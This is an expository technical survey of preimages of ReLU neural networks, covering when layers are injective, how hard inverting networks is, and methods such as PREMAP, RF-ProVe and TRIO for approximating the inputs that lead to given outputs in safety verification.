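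The weaker condition makes the network injective within each cell, but inputs in different cells could still have the same output. Stojnic interprets it as a guarantee that a given input shares its output with no other. But if the input is fixed before the weights are drawn, a ratio slightly above 2 in every layer is enough for that guarantee. About half of the last layer's units are then active, which gives more than n equations. The previous layer's possible outputs form finitely many flat pieces of at most n dimensions. With probability 1, the true output is the only point on these pieces that satisfies all the equations. The same argument applies to each earlier layer in turn, whatever the network's depth.

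### From random weights to trained ones

Layers often start training with independent random weights and zero biases, so the threshold describes them reasonably well at that point. The weights need not be Gaussian, since the limiting soft minimum is the same for any independent weights with mean zero, variance 1 and bounded third moments, as Maillard and colleagues note. Training then adjusts the weights and biases to the data, so they are no longer independent.

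An untrained layer's outputs can determine every input in a dataset even if the layer is not injective. For example, a random layer with 1,960 units has 2.5 times as many units as an MNIST image has pixels (784). On average, each of the 70,000 MNIST images activates about 980 units. The probability that any of them activates fewer than 784 is less than one in a trillion, so almost certainly no other input shares an output with any of them. The layer is still almost certainly not injective, because an input chosen to suit its particular weights can activate fewer than 784 units.

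Training can remove this advantage. With random weights, the 3,500-unit layer that Behrmann and colleagues trained on MNIST would have about 1,750 active units for each image, rarely more than 100 above or below that. After training, each test image activated at most about 1,000 units, and often too few to determine the input.

A trained layer wider than 7n can lose information, and one narrower than 4n can be injective. We have to examine a layer's weights and biases to decide whether it is injective, and Froese and colleagues proved that this problem is coNP-complete.

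## Preimages through several layers

A deep network applies its layers in sequence, so we can find the preimage of an output by working backwards from the last layer. In a two-layer network, the last layer's preimage of an output y is a polyhedron P. Some vectors in P have negative entries, which no ReLU layer produces, and others may lie outside the first layer's range for other reasons. The network's preimage of y is the set of inputs that the first layer maps into P.

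### The backward recursion

To pull P back through the first layer, we take one activation pattern at a time. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. For inputs with this pattern,

u = D(W₁x + b₁),

where W₁ and b₁ are the first layer's weights and biases. Substituting this into the constraints that define P gives linear equations and inequalities in x. Together with the inequalities for the pattern itself, they define a polyhedron, which may be empty. The preimage is the union of these polyhedra over all patterns. In a deeper network, each polyhedron becomes the target set for the layer before it.

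In each backward step, Forets and Schilling undo the ReLU and then the affine map. The preimage of a polyhedron Cz ≤ d under the affine map z = Wx + b is the polyhedron CWx ≤ d − Cb, so this part needs no matrix inverse, and only undoing the ReLU can turn one polyhedron into several.

A vector that the earlier layers cannot produce has an empty preimage, so it disappears at a later step and we don't have to identify it beforehand. Discarding vectors with negative entries straight away still saves work, and Vallin and colleagues do this in their version of the recursion.

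The output y shows which units of the last layer are active, so the union contains at most one polyhedron for each activation pattern of the earlier layers. With k layers of n units each, there can be up to 2^((k−1)n) polyhedra. Forets and Schilling noticed that most of these polyhedra were empty in their experiments with wide layers. The number of non-empty pieces can still be exponential. Vallin and colleagues study networks with n inputs, one layer of n ReLU units and a single output, which is a weighted sum of the units plus a constant. In general position, the preimage of the output 0 has 2ⁿ − 2^q flat pieces, where q is the number of output weights with the same sign as the constant. For ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1, q is 0 and the three pieces are the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and a ray from each end. With 20 inputs and q = 0, there are more than a million pieces.

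### Preimages in separate parts

The network

f(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

has one input, two hidden units and one output. It computes 1 − |x| when x is between −1 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. Let u₁ = ReLU(x) and u₂ = ReLU(−x).

| Output | Non-negative (u₁, u₂) that give this output | Inputs x |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none, since u₁ + u₂ would have to be −1 | none |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.5 | the segment from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5) | −0.5 and 0.5 |
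| 0 | all pairs with u₁ + u₂ ≥ 1 | x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1 |

A single layer's preimages are convex, so they can't be in two separate parts. The last layer's preimage of 0.5 is a line segment. But u₁ and u₂ are never both positive, so the only points on this segment that the first layer can output are its two endpoints, which come from different inputs.

A preimage can also be connected without being convex. Lei and colleagues give the example ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) − ReLU(3x₁ + x₂)). The inputs (−1, 1) and (1, 3) both give the output 1, but their midpoint, (0, 2), gives 2. The preimage of 1 consists of two rays that meet at (−0.2, 0.6).

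Trained networks can also have separated preimages. Forets and Schilling trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to approximate x²/20 for x between −20 and 20. They then computed which inputs give outputs between 100 and 105, far above any in the training data. These inputs form two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. The true function is between 100 and 105 when |x| is between 44.72 and 45.83, so the network's preimage correctly has one interval on each side of zero, but both are too far from zero.

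Layer widths affect whether a preimage can split into disconnected pieces. A classifier's decision region is the set of inputs it assigns to one class. Vallin and colleagues reported in 2024 that with some activation functions, including leaky ReLU, decision regions are connected if no layer is wider than the one before it and every weight matrix has full rank. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) shows why the width condition is needed, using a network that narrows from two inputs to one unit and then widens to two. One of the network's decision regions consists of two separate half-planes, x₁ + x₂ > 2 and x₁ + x₂ < −4.

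The guarantee does not extend to ReLU networks with three layers. Let the first layer compute u₁ = ReLU(x₁) and u₂ = ReLU(x₂), and let the rest of the network compute

ReLU(ReLU(1 − 2u₁ + u₂) + ReLU(1 + u₁ − 2u₂)).

The widths never increase, and all three weight matrices have full rank. For the output 3, the preimage under the last two layers is connected and consists of a segment and two rays. The first layer's ReLU outputs only non-negative vectors, which excludes the segment because it lies on the line u₁ + u₂ = −1. The non-negative part of the preimage is two separate rays, starting at (0, 2) and (2, 0), and their preimages under the first layer are also separate. With a leaky ReLU, which can output negative numbers, the segment would remain.

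### The cost of finding one input

For a single layer, a linear program finds an input that gives a known output or shows that none exists. Lei and colleagues proved that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete for networks with four layers and two outputs.

Separated preimages explain the difficulty. Suppose a network contains the hidden units ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ) for each of n inputs, and the second layer adds up each pair. If all n sums equal 1, every xᵢ must be 1 or −1, so the preimage consists of 2ⁿ separate points. We can read each point as a list of true and false values. The logic problem 3-SAT asks whether some such list satisfies a set of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Following Lei and colleagues, we add one hidden unit per clause, in this case

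ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2),

which is 1 if the list violates the clause and 0 if it satisfies it. One more output adds up the clause units. An input that makes this output 0 and the other n outputs 1 exists exactly when the clauses have a solution. Two layers are therefore already enough to make the problem NP-hard, provided that the number of outputs can grow with the number of inputs.

Duman Keles and Hegde (2023), in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, derived a stronger bound of about 2ⁿ steps for four-layer networks. They assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis. Fortnow reported in October 2026 that the ordinary hypothesis had been refuted. This also refutes the strong version, so their proof no longer supports the bound. The NP-completeness result does not depend on either hypothesis.

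The recursion is easy when each step leaves a single point, because only one vector then has to be pulled back. Wide random layers usually meet this condition. Lei and colleagues tested random networks with 250 hidden units and 600 outputs. Solving one layer at a time recovered the input in all 200 runs for inputs with up to 109 dimensions, while gradient descent failed completely at 60 or more. On average, about 125 of the 250 hidden units are active, so the first layer usually gives enough equations to solve for 109 unknowns, but not for many more.

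### Which losses are permanent

If the first layer gives two inputs the same output, no later layer can restore the difference. Skip connections, which carry earlier values past a layer, can avoid this loss.

A later layer that is not injective may do no harm. Puthawala and colleagues take an injective layer ReLU(Wx) and follow it with a layer whose weight matrix is the identity matrix I:

ReLU(I·ReLU(Wx)) = ReLU(Wx).

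On its own, the second layer sends every vector with only negative entries to zero. But it never receives such a vector here, and it leaves non-negative vectors unchanged.

A two-layer network is therefore injective exactly when its first layer is injective and its second layer maps different outputs of the first to different vectors. The network f above meets the first condition but not the second. As Behrmann and colleagues point out, studying several layers means examining each layer's range as well as its weights. A network is injective if each of its layers is injective on all possible inputs, but it may still be injective if a layer after the first is not.

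### Doubling the dimension once

A layer that is injective on its whole input space needs at least two units per input. If every layer had to meet this condition, each would be at least twice as wide as the one before. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the fifth layer would need at least 25,088 units.

Puthawala and colleagues avoid this growth by placing random linear maps between injective ReLU networks. With probability 1, such a map can reduce the dimension to 2n + 1, where n is the input dimension of the whole network, without giving any two inputs the same output. For MNIST, 2n + 1 is 1,569. The next injective layer needs twice as many units, 3,138, but another random map then brings the dimension back to 1,569, so the widths stop growing however many layers follow. Each random map can be merged into the weights of the next layer, so it needs no layer of its own. The hidden layers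 are still about four times as wide as the input, and only the final output is about twice as wide.

Counting equations shows where 2n + 1 comes from. Let F be the injective network before the random map B. Two inputs x and x′ collide if

B(F(x) − F(x′)) = 0.

If B has 2n + 1 rows, this gives 2n + 1 equations, while x and x′ together have only 2n coordinates. For inputs in any pair of cells, the equations are linear, and with random coefficients they almost surely have no solution with x ≠ x′. There are finitely many pairs, so almost surely none contains a collision.

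With weights chosen for the purpose, n + 1 outputs can be enough. For two inputs, let s = max(0, −x₁, −x₂). Three ReLU layers can compute the outputs

(x₁ + s, x₂ + s, s).

None of these is negative, so the final ReLU changes nothing, and subtracting the third output from each of the other two recovers the input. A single injective layer would need four units. A network on Rⁿ that ends in a ReLU needs more than n outputs to be injective. Puthawala and colleagues note that an injective ReLU network from Rⁿ to Rⁿ must produce every vector in Rⁿ, including those with negative entries, which a final ReLU cannot output.

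They also use random maps to prove that injective networks can approximate any continuous function with at least 2n + 1 outputs, even one that is not injective, as closely as we like on a closed and bounded set. For example, a network that approximates sin x becomes injective if we add the outputs αReLU(x) and αReLU(−x), for any α > 0. If α is one millionth, two inputs that are 3 apart and have the same approximate sine produce outputs that differ by at most 0.000003 in each coordinate, so an injective network can nearly merge distinct inputs.

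### Convolutional layers as cones

In a convolutional layer, every unit applies the same weights to a different small window of the input, such as three neighbouring pixels. Carlsson hoped this regularity would make preimages through many layers easier to describe. He considers networks with a single channel (one number per position) and the same bias for every unit in a layer. He leaves out pooling, which merges neighbouring outputs, and the fully connected layers that usually come last.

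At the edge of the input, part of the window extends past the end. Carlsson lets that part wrap around to the other end, which makes the weight matrix circulant, meaning each row is the previous row shifted by one place. He regards the resulting error as negligible when a window covers about 10 positions out of 1,000.

All rows of a circulant matrix have the same sum, a. If every unit has bias b and a is not zero, the point whose coordinates all equal −b/a lies on every unit's hyperplane. This point is on the identity line, the line through the origin and (1, 1, …, 1). Cyclically shifting the coordinates by one place maps each hyperplane to the next. If the matrix is invertible, the hyperplanes therefore bound a regular cone around the identity line, and the layer projects its inputs onto this cone before applying an affine map.

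Carlsson sets aside non-invertible circulant matrices as special cases. These include the matrix of every filter whose weights add up to zero, such as (−1, 1), which detects edges by taking the difference between neighbouring pixels. Such a matrix maps (1, 1, …, 1) to zero, and with a non-zero bias its hyperplanes have no common point.

### Nested cones and contraction

Every layer after the first receives non-negative inputs, which also fill a cone with its tip at the origin. Carlsson calls the next layer's cone nested if it lies inside this input cone and its rotation is suitably limited. Complete nesting ensures that the layer never maps a face of the input cone to a face of higher dimension.

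For example, the two-input layer with units ReLU(x₁ − 0.25x₂ − 0.5) and ReLU(x₂ − 0.25x₁ − 0.5) has a nested cone. It maps (4, 0) to (3.5, 0), and any non-negative input with a zero in one position gives an output with a zero in the same position. If we change both weights of −0.25 to 0.25, the cone widens and its edges leave the non-negative quadrant. The layer then maps (4, 0) to (3.5, 0.5), which has two positive entries instead of one. Near this input the layer is affine and one-to-one, and Carlsson describes such a layer as "wasted" there because it neither contracts the data nor bends preimages.

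For any number of inputs, zeros stay in place for every non-negative input exactly when the bias and all weights on other positions are at most 0. This strong restriction rules out, for instance, a blurring filter with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which spreads large positive values to neighbouring positions. Carlsson allows for partial nesting, where contraction holds only in part of the input space.

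Repeating a nested layer can turn more and more entries into zeros, and the set of inputs that produce each output grows. In Carlsson's plots of two-unit networks with three and six layers, most of the input area maps to (0, 0). But contraction alone gives simple preimages. For example, applying ReLU(x − 1) to each coordinate three times is the same as applying ReLU(x − 3) once, so the extra layers add no bends. Varying the weights bends the preimages, but large changes can break the nesting.

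Carlsson also shows how a curved set of inputs can become flat. In a network with three units per layer, he starts with a flat triangle of final outputs that has one corner on each coordinate axis. Pulling it back through the last layer adds a flat strip along each edge and a flat piece at each corner, giving seven pieces in all, which agrees with Vallin and colleagues' formula, 2³ − 1. The planes of the previous layer cut this surface, and the cuts produce further pieces. Vallin and colleagues observe that these pieces are far from independent, because all the new directions at a layer come from only n vectors, the columns of W⁻¹.

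### What the cones explain about depth

The symmetry of the cones and the contraction under complete nesting follow from the geometry, but Carlsson's explanation of why deep networks work well is a conjecture. He suggests that many layers with small filters can each bend the preimages a little while keeping the cones nested, so depth resolves the conflict between bending and contraction. He also suggests that small filters restrict how far the cones can rotate, and that this might explain why networks with many parameters still perform well on new data. An unrestricted cone in n dimensions has n − 2 degrees of freedom for rotation, while a filter with three weights leaves only one.

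Carlsson supports these ideas with two- and three-dimensional drawings and the known success of deep networks with small filters, but he does not measure whether the cones in trained networks are nested. Most practical convolutional networks use many channels, and a layer with more output channels than input channels has more hyperplanes than dimensions, so the hyperplanes generally don't meet at a point. Extra channels can also prevent contraction. For example, a layer without biases is injective if it has two output channels with opposite filters, c and −c, and the circulant matrix of c is invertible.

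Behrmann and colleagues also cite a network that Jacobsen and others successfully trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This network is one-to-one up to its last layer, so good classification does not require hidden layers to give different inputs exactly the same activation. But the network responds very weakly to many changes in the image, so giving different inputs nearly the same activation may still matter.

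## Computing which inputs lead to a range of outputs

In practice, we rarely need the inputs that produce one exact output. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Ties aside, it assigns an input to class 1 if

y₁ − yᵢ ≥ 0 for every other class i.

These inequalities describe a polyhedron of outputs, and the inputs assigned to class 1 form its preimage. For a controller, the preimage of such a polyhedron contains all the situations in which the network chooses a given action, such as braking. The last layer of these networks usually has no ReLU, so scores can be negative. Most methods confine the inputs to a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input.

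The network f(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) from the previous section is a small test case. With x restricted to values between −1 and 1, f(x) = 1 − |x|, so the inputs with an output of at least 0.5 are those with |x| ≤ 0.5. A general method has to find this set from the weights alone.

### Working backwards through the layers

The backward recursion from the previous section also works for a range of outputs. For a layer with n units, Forets and Schilling go through all 2ⁿ sign combinations of the pre-activations and drop the inactive units from the inequalities that define the range.

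In the test case, the outer ReLU and the constant 1 turn f(x) ≥ 0.5 into ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ 0.5, where z₁ = x and z₂ = −x. The two hidden units have four sign combinations:

| Signs | Remaining condition | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ > 0, z₂ > 0 | z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0.5 | none |
| z₁ > 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | z₁ ≤ 0.5 | 0 < x ≤ 0.5 |
| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ > 0 | z₂ ≤ 0.5 | −0.5 ≤ x < 0 |
| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ 0.5, always true | x = 0 |

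Together, the pieces give |x| ≤ 0.5.

If the preimage of a range is empty, the network never produces an output in that range. Forets and Schilling used this to prove that their network for approximating x²/20 never outputs a negative number. The last layer alone is enough to prove this, because its weights and bias are all positive and its inputs cannot be negative.

### Walking from cell to cell

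Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, instead compute the preimage one cell of the whole network at a time. Their algorithm starts with the cell containing a given input. The network is affine on that cell, so the algorithm needs only one affine map to find which inputs in the cell produce outputs in the range. It then repeats this for neighbouring cells until it has covered the box.

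To find a cell's neighbours, the algorithm must identify which inequalities form the cell's faces. Every unit contributes one inequality, but many are redundant. The algorithm tests each inequality with a linear program that maximises its left side subject to all the others. If the maximum doesn't exceed the right side, the inequality is redundant and can be removed. For each remaining face, the algorithm computes the activation pattern on the other side. Only units whose boundary contains that face can switch, apart from units whose pre-activation is zero throughout the cell.

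In the test case, a walk might start at x = 0.3. Its cell runs from 0 to 1, where f(x) = 1 − x, so the cell contributes 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5. Crossing x = 0 switches ReLU(x) off and ReLU(−x) on, because both have their boundary there. In the next cell, f(x) = 1 + x, so that cell contributes −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.

Working backwards through the layers gives no inputs until it reaches the first layer. Walking from cell to cell gives part of the preimage after each cell, so a safety check can stop at the first unsafe input. Walking also needs less memory, because it only has to keep the activation patterns of the visited cells.

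Vincent and Schwager were surprised to find that several trained networks with as many outputs as inputs were one-to-one and had a continuous inverse. For such a network, the preimage of a connected range of outputs is also connected, so a search that moves from cell to neighboring cell only needs to visit cells that intersect the preimage. This made their computation 16 times faster for a learned model of an oscillator.

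### What an exact answer costs

A random network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten units had 166 cells. Vincent and Schwager report that networks with only a few hundred units can have between 100,000 and a million cells in the input box of interest. Their largest example, a system that steers an aircraft along a runway, had about 100,000 cells.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for an older exact method, by Matoba and Fleuret, on even smaller networks. The method took 53 minutes on average for a network with two inputs and 20 hidden units, and 106 minutes for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 21 hidden units. Both times come to about 3 milliseconds for each conceivable activation pattern (2²⁰ and 2²¹), which suggests that the method goes through all of them. Most of that work is avoidable, because if the 20 units form a single layer, their boundary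 lines cut the input plane into at most 211 cells, each with a single activation pattern.

No method can avoid the growth in every case, though. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 proof that computing exact preimages is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

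Even computing the volume of a preimage, without describing its shape, is #P-hard, because it can be used to count the solutions to a 3-SAT problem. The proof uses the construction from the previous section, with each input limited to values between −1 and 1. The network outputs every |xᵢ| and the sum of the clause units, and the output range requires every |xᵢ| to be at least 0.9 and the sum to be 0. Each xᵢ is then within 0.1 of 1 or −1, so the input still represents a list of true and false values. A clause unit is 0 if the list satisfies its clause and at least 0.7 if it doesn't. The preimage therefore consists of one cube with sides of 0.1 for each list that satisfies all the clauses. Dividing the preimage's volume by 0.1ⁿ gives the number of solutions.

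### Bounding the network between two linear functions

Approximate methods compute an inner approximation, which contains only inputs whose outputs lie in the range but may miss some, or an outer approximation, which contains all such inputs and possibly others. PREMAP, a program by Zhang and colleagues, computes both kinds by bounding the network between two linear functions of its input.

Suppose a unit's pre-activation z stays between l and u throughout the box. If l ≥ 0, the unit's output is z, and if u ≤ 0, it is 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the output lies between two straight lines:

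αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the points on the ReLU's graph at l and u. To bound the network from below, the method works backward from the output, replacing each such unit with its lower line where its weight is positive and its upper line where its weight is negative. This gives a linear function of x that never exceeds the network's output in the box. Wherever in the box this function is at least 0.5, so is the output, so these inputs form an inner approximation for the range f(x) ≥ 0.5. Swapping the lines gives an upper bound on the output and an outer approximation. If several inequalities define the range, each gives one inequality on x, and together with the box these define a polytope.

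In the test case, both hidden pre-activations run from −1 to 1. The upper lines are (1 + x)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x), and they add up to 1 for every x. The lower bound is therefore

f(x) ≥ 1 − 1 = 0,

which certifies nothing, since we need at least 0.5. Each upper line is off by 1/2 at x = 0, and the two errors together equal the full height of f. No choice of α helps, because the upper lines do not depend on it. The upper bound does depend on it. With α = 1 for ReLU(x) and α = 0 for ReLU(−x), the bound is f(x) ≤ 1 − x, and the outer approximation runs from −1 to 0.5.

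Splitting the box once, at zero, makes the inner and outer approximations both equal the true preimage. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is 0, so both bounds become 1 − x, which gives 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5. The other half gives −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.

### Where to split

Larger networks need many splits, so PREMAP splits the part of the box where the volume between the approximation and the preimage is largest. It estimates this volume from random inputs drawn from each part. It also adjusts the values of α by gradient descent to make inner approximations larger and outer ones smaller. Sampling error can't make the polytopes invalid, because each comes from a proved bound, and stopping early gives a looser approximation that is still valid.

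PREMAP can split the input box by halving it along one input or by fixing the sign of one unit's pre-activation. Halving the box may settle the signs of many units at once, and it works well when there are few inputs. On a small box for Dubins rejoin, an aerospace control task, Zhang and colleagues needed 2 polytopes when splitting on inputs and 226 when splitting on units. With hundreds of pixels, halving each input in turn is infeasible, and fixing signs works better.

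Fixing a unit's sign removes the error from its two lines and also restricts the inputs, which should tighten the bounds elsewhere. PREMAP adds this restriction to the bound with an adjustable multiplier. For an MNIST image in which every pixel could change by up to 0.09, the multipliers raised the coverage of the inner approximation from 0.165 to 0.751.

### How much of the preimage the polytopes cover

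Coverage is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the preimage, so it is at most 1 for an inner approximation and at least 1 for an outer one. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from random samples. Their inner approximations included these:

| Task | Hidden units | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, average of four ranges | 20 | 4 | 0.945 | 1.1 s |
| Collision avoidance, average of nine networks | 21 | 15 | 0.908 | 10.8 s |
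| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 layers of 64 | 66 | 0.755 | 31 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 2 layers of 64 | 97 | 0.751 | 76 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 2 layers of 256 | 677 | 0.750 | 590 s |
| MNIST, every pixel within 0.09 | 6 layers of 100 | 563 | 0.751 | 366 s |
| MNIST, any 8 × 7 patch in a corner | 6 layers of 100 | 954 | 0.214 | 677 s |

PREMAP stops once it reaches a target, which was 0.9 in the first two rows and 0.75 in the others. The values near 0.75 are therefore where it stopped, and it missed its target only in the last row. Outer approximations often took less computation. For Dubins rejoin, 43 polytopes brought the coverage down to 1.244 in 42 seconds.

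Coverage by volume is hard to interpret when a network has hundreds of inputs. Shrinking every side of a 784-dimensional box by less than 0.04% removes a quarter of its volume. We therefore can't infer from a coverage of 0.75 how close the nearest uncovered image is to the original.

A coverage estimate based on samples cannot replace a check that no input in the box causes an error. When Zhang and colleagues allowed each pixel of an MNIST image to change by up to 0.04, α,β-CROWN, a leading verification program, did not determine within its time limit whether the classification could change. PREMAP found two polytopes in 3 seconds that covered an estimated 100% of the box. Every image in the polytopes is guaranteed to keep its class, but the estimate relies on a few thousand samples, which can easily miss a small region outside the polytopes.

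Zhang and colleagues used inner approximations made of polytopes to verify that networks choose the right action for at least 90% of the inputs in a box. This took 5.6 seconds for collision avoidance, where the polytopes filled 90.8% of the box, and 429 seconds for the spacecraft, where they filled 90.0%. Their algorithm compares an estimate of the polytopes' volume with the threshold, so proving a result as close as 90.0% requires the exact volume.

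### From INVPROP to convolutional networks

PREMAP builds on earlier work, including INVPROP, which Kotha and colleagues introduced in 2023 for outer approximations. INVPROP uses the output range to tighten the bounds on hidden units, since only inputs that lead to that range matter. Zhang and colleagues note that the computation needed to tighten every layer this way grows with the square of the network's depth, while PREMAP's grows linearly.

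On the parking task, INVPROP gave slightly tighter outer approximations than PREMAP in less time. On larger controllers, PREMAP usually did much better. For Dubins rejoin, INVPROP's inner approximation had a coverage of 0.441 after six minutes, while PREMAP's had 0.765 after 13 seconds. For the outer approximations of the pole-balancing network, INVPROP took 225 seconds and PREMAP took 6 seconds, but these times are less comparable because INVPROP reached a tighter coverage of 1.119 and PREMAP stopped at 1.242.

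*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends PREMAP to convolutional networks in a new version, PREMAP2. The first layer of one such network has 28,800 units, so it matters a great deal which unit is split. PREMAP gives priority to units that divide the samples evenly, while PREMAP2 gives priority to units whose straight-line bounds cause the largest errors. PREMAP2 also draws new samples when a part of the box has too few, and skips the computationally intensive optimisation where the samples show that it is unnecessary.

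Björklund and colleagues tested both versions on 32 × 32 images of traffic signs, in which a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels could take any colours. Within ten minutes per image, PREMAP2 reached a coverage of 0.9 for 85% of the images with a fully connected network and 70% with a convolutional one. The original reached it for 50% and 36%, and ProbSpec, another program that splits only the inputs, for 29% and 13%.

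PREMAP2 did worse than the original PREMAP on Dubins rejoin. Björklund and colleagues split only units, and their inner approximation had a coverage of 0.465 after ten minutes. The original PREMAP split inputs and reached 0.751 on the same box in about three minutes. For a network with few inputs, the kind of split can matter more than PREMAP2's other improvements.

Inner and outer approximations together divide the inputs into three groups. Björklund and colleagues applied this to a two-input network that Kotha and colleagues had trained to recognise outliers (inputs unlike the normal training data). The network is guaranteed to classify inputs outside the outer approximation as outliers and inputs inside the inner approximation as normal, while the rest remain undecided. The guarantee covers only how the network classifies an input, and that classification may still be wrong.

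### Guarantees from random samples

RF-ProVe, a method by Marzari and colleagues, trades certainty for speed. It labels 20,000 random inputs by whether the network's output lies in the range, then trains many small decision trees on them. Each tree divides the input space into boxes by comparing one coordinate at a time with a threshold. RF-ProVe selects the boxes in which every labeled input produces an output in the range, and tests each box with new random inputs.

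The number of test inputs follows from a short calculation. If less than a fraction R of a box is correct, n independent random inputs all pass with a probability below Rⁿ. Keeping this probability below δ requires

n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

Marzari and colleagues choose R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, which gives 1,379 inputs. A box that is less than 99.5% correct then passes less than 0.1% of the time.

For Dubins rejoin, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, and about 0.3% of the volume it returned was wrong. PREMAP covered 79% of the preimage with 1,002 polytopes in 656 seconds and made no errors.

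The 0.1% limit applies to each box separately, so up to one in 1,000 bad candidates would pass on average. Roughly doubling the number of inputs tested per box, from 1,379 to 2,757, would bring the chance of any bad box passing below 0.1%, even with 1,000 candidates. RF-ProVe also accepts a box without testing fresh inputs if it already contains enough of the training inputs. The calculation does not strictly apply there, since the tree picked the box because those inputs had the right label.

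Another theorem guarantees coverage if the preimage is a union of boxes of at least a minimum size, but the faces of a ReLU network's preimage are usually slanted. The theorem also requires more than a billion training inputs for the four-input pole-balancing task at the tree depth of 5 that Marzari and colleagues used. The reported coverage is therefore an estimate, based on 10,000 samples.

### Finding errors in safety certificates

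An approximate preimage with no guarantee can still be useful if another program checks the final result. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train networks that certify which states of a machine are safe. A network V certifies a state x if V(x) ≤ 0. Every certified state must satisfy the safety limits, and the next state under a fixed controller must also be certified. If both conditions hold, a machine that starts in the certified set never leaves it.

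The states that violate a condition form a preimage. An earlier approach looked for them one at a time by gradient search, which can miss whole regions. Clement and colleagues enclose the violations in boxes with a method based on RF-ProVe, sample states from the boxes, and retrain the network on those that violate the condition. A box may also contain states that satisfy the condition, but these only waste some samples because the program checks each state before using it. When the search finds no more violations, an exact verifier checks the entire certificate.

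For a robot arm with six state variables, the share of truly safe states that were certified rose from 49% to 70%, and the average time fell from 133 to 29 minutes. For the pole on a cart, the share stayed at about 45%, and the time fell from 139 to 33 minutes. Clement and colleagues attribute the flat share to curved violation regions, which boxes fit poorly.

The final proof is about a ReLU network that approximates the machine's behaviour, so it applies to the machine only if the network is exact on the certified set. Experiments with a simulated small racing car suggest that such assumptions matter. Used alone, the certified controller collided with obstacles in four of five runs, which could not have happened if the car had started in the certified set and behaved exactly as modelled. A combined system had no collisions in five runs. It let an ordinary controller drive, switched to the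 certified one when the next state would leave the certified set, and braked if the car was already outside it.

### Models designed to have exact preimages

Another way around the difficulty is to replace the ReLU network with a model whose preimages are easy to write down. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, propose a model called TRIO, which has a single output:

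F(x) = the smallest of βᵣ + φᵣ(dᵣ(x)), over r = 1, …, Q.

Here dᵣ(x) measures the distance from x to a learned centre, with directions stretched by learned amounts, and βᵣ is a constant. The function φᵣ is strictly increasing with φᵣ(0) = 0, and can be a neural network.

The smallest of several numbers is at most g exactly when at least one of them is. Because φᵣ is increasing, the condition βᵣ + φᵣ(dᵣ(x)) ≤ g sets an upper limit on the distance dᵣ(x), so the inputs that satisfy it form an ellipsoid. The preimage of all outputs up to g is therefore a union of at most Q ellipsoids, and finding each one requires inverting one function of a single variable. The test case fits this form because 1 − f(x) = |x| is the distance from x to 0, so the condition f(x) ≥ 0.5 becomes |x| ≤ 0.5.

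On a standard test function with two inputs, Hess and Feuerriegel computed the preimage with TRIO in 0.01 seconds. PREMAP2 took 228 seconds to cover 80% of the preimage of an ordinary network trained on the same function. TRIO's preimage is exact for the trained model, which only approximates the true function. The overlap between the model's preimage and the true one was 96% of the area of their union.

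Hess and Feuerriegel prove that TRIO can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set, along with its preimages, as closely as we like. For functions with limited steepness, their error bound shrinks in proportion to Q^(−1/d), where Q is the number of ellipsoids and d is the number of inputs. Halving the bound takes 4 times as many ellipsoids with two inputs and about a million times as many with 20.

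## Inputs with nearly the same activation

An injective layer gives different inputs different activations, but the difference can be too small for a computer to store. For example, take the layer with units

ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₁ + δx₂), ReLU(−x₁) and ReLU(−x₁ − δx₂),

where δ = 10⁻⁸. Its rows form opposite pairs, so it is injective. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the activations (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1.00000005, 0, 0). In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012. The computer therefore rounds the second activation to (1, 1, 0, 0), and the two inputs become indistinguishable.

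### The lower Lipschitz bound

The lower Lipschitz bound of a map f is the largest number κ for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ κ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. In other words, κ is the least output distance per unit of input distance. In the example above, it is at most 10⁻⁸. If we know an activation only to within ε, any two inputs that fit it have activations at most 2ε apart, so the inputs themselves are at most 2ε/κ apart.

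Every map with a positive κ is injective, but the converse is false. The function x³ is injective and has κ = 0. It sends 0.01 and −0.01 to numbers only 0.000002 apart, and the ratio of output distance to input distance approaches zero as the two inputs approach zero. An injective single ReLU layer on Rⁿ, however, always has a positive κ, because it has only finitely many activation patterns and each one shrinks distances by a limited factor.

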